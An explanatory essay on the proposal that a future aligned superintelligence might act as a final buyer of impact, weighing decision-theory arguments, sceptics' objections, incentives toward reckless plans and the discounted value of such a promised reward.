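Some people in AI safety take seriously Manifund's half-joking idea that a future aligned AI might be the final buyer of impact. They argue that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares human values, it will be immensely rich and better than anyone at working out who helped. It could divide some of its wealth according to how much good people did beforehand.

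Such an AI would have no obvious reason to pay, since it can't change the past. Supporters answer with an argument from decision theory. An agent that can be relied on to reward help will receive more of it, so a wise agent rewards help even after receiving it. One supporter estimated a roughly 70% chance that a civilisation that came through the transition well would spend a decent amount on such rewards. A sceptic replied that nobody can yet do the mathematics for this case. People today may understand a superintelligence too poorly for its future choices to give them any real incentive.

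Societies have put up statues to scientists and campaigners but have seldom paid them or their descendants large sums for past work. One researcher objected that a superintelligence might behave differently because the rewards would cost it so little, but also noted that no AI company or government had promised such rewards.

Rewards that only survivors can collect could also encourage recklessness. One critic imagined a choice between two plans. The first has a 90% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that you save the world. The second has an 85% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance that somebody else saves it. A selfish person who expects a fortune for saving the world may choose the first plan, even though it is more dangerous. To prevent this, the AI would have to reward people for how good their choices looked at the time, and announce that rule in a way people today would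 believe.

Each assumption lowers the value of the promise. If the AI has a 50% chance of being built and aligned, a 70% chance of then paying, and a 20% chance of identifying and rewarding the right people, the combined chance is 7%. The reward would have to be about 14 times as large to compensate. A superintelligence could easily afford that, so it is more doubtful whether anyone would change their plans today for such a reward.

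People who believe in the reward should be willing to buy a share of it now, so a market could test that belief. The researcher who doubted the historical precedents offered to sell shares in any future prizes to someone who expected those prizes to reach at least 1% of the value of the researcher's impact, but doubted the sale would go through because money was so valuable for other things at the time.
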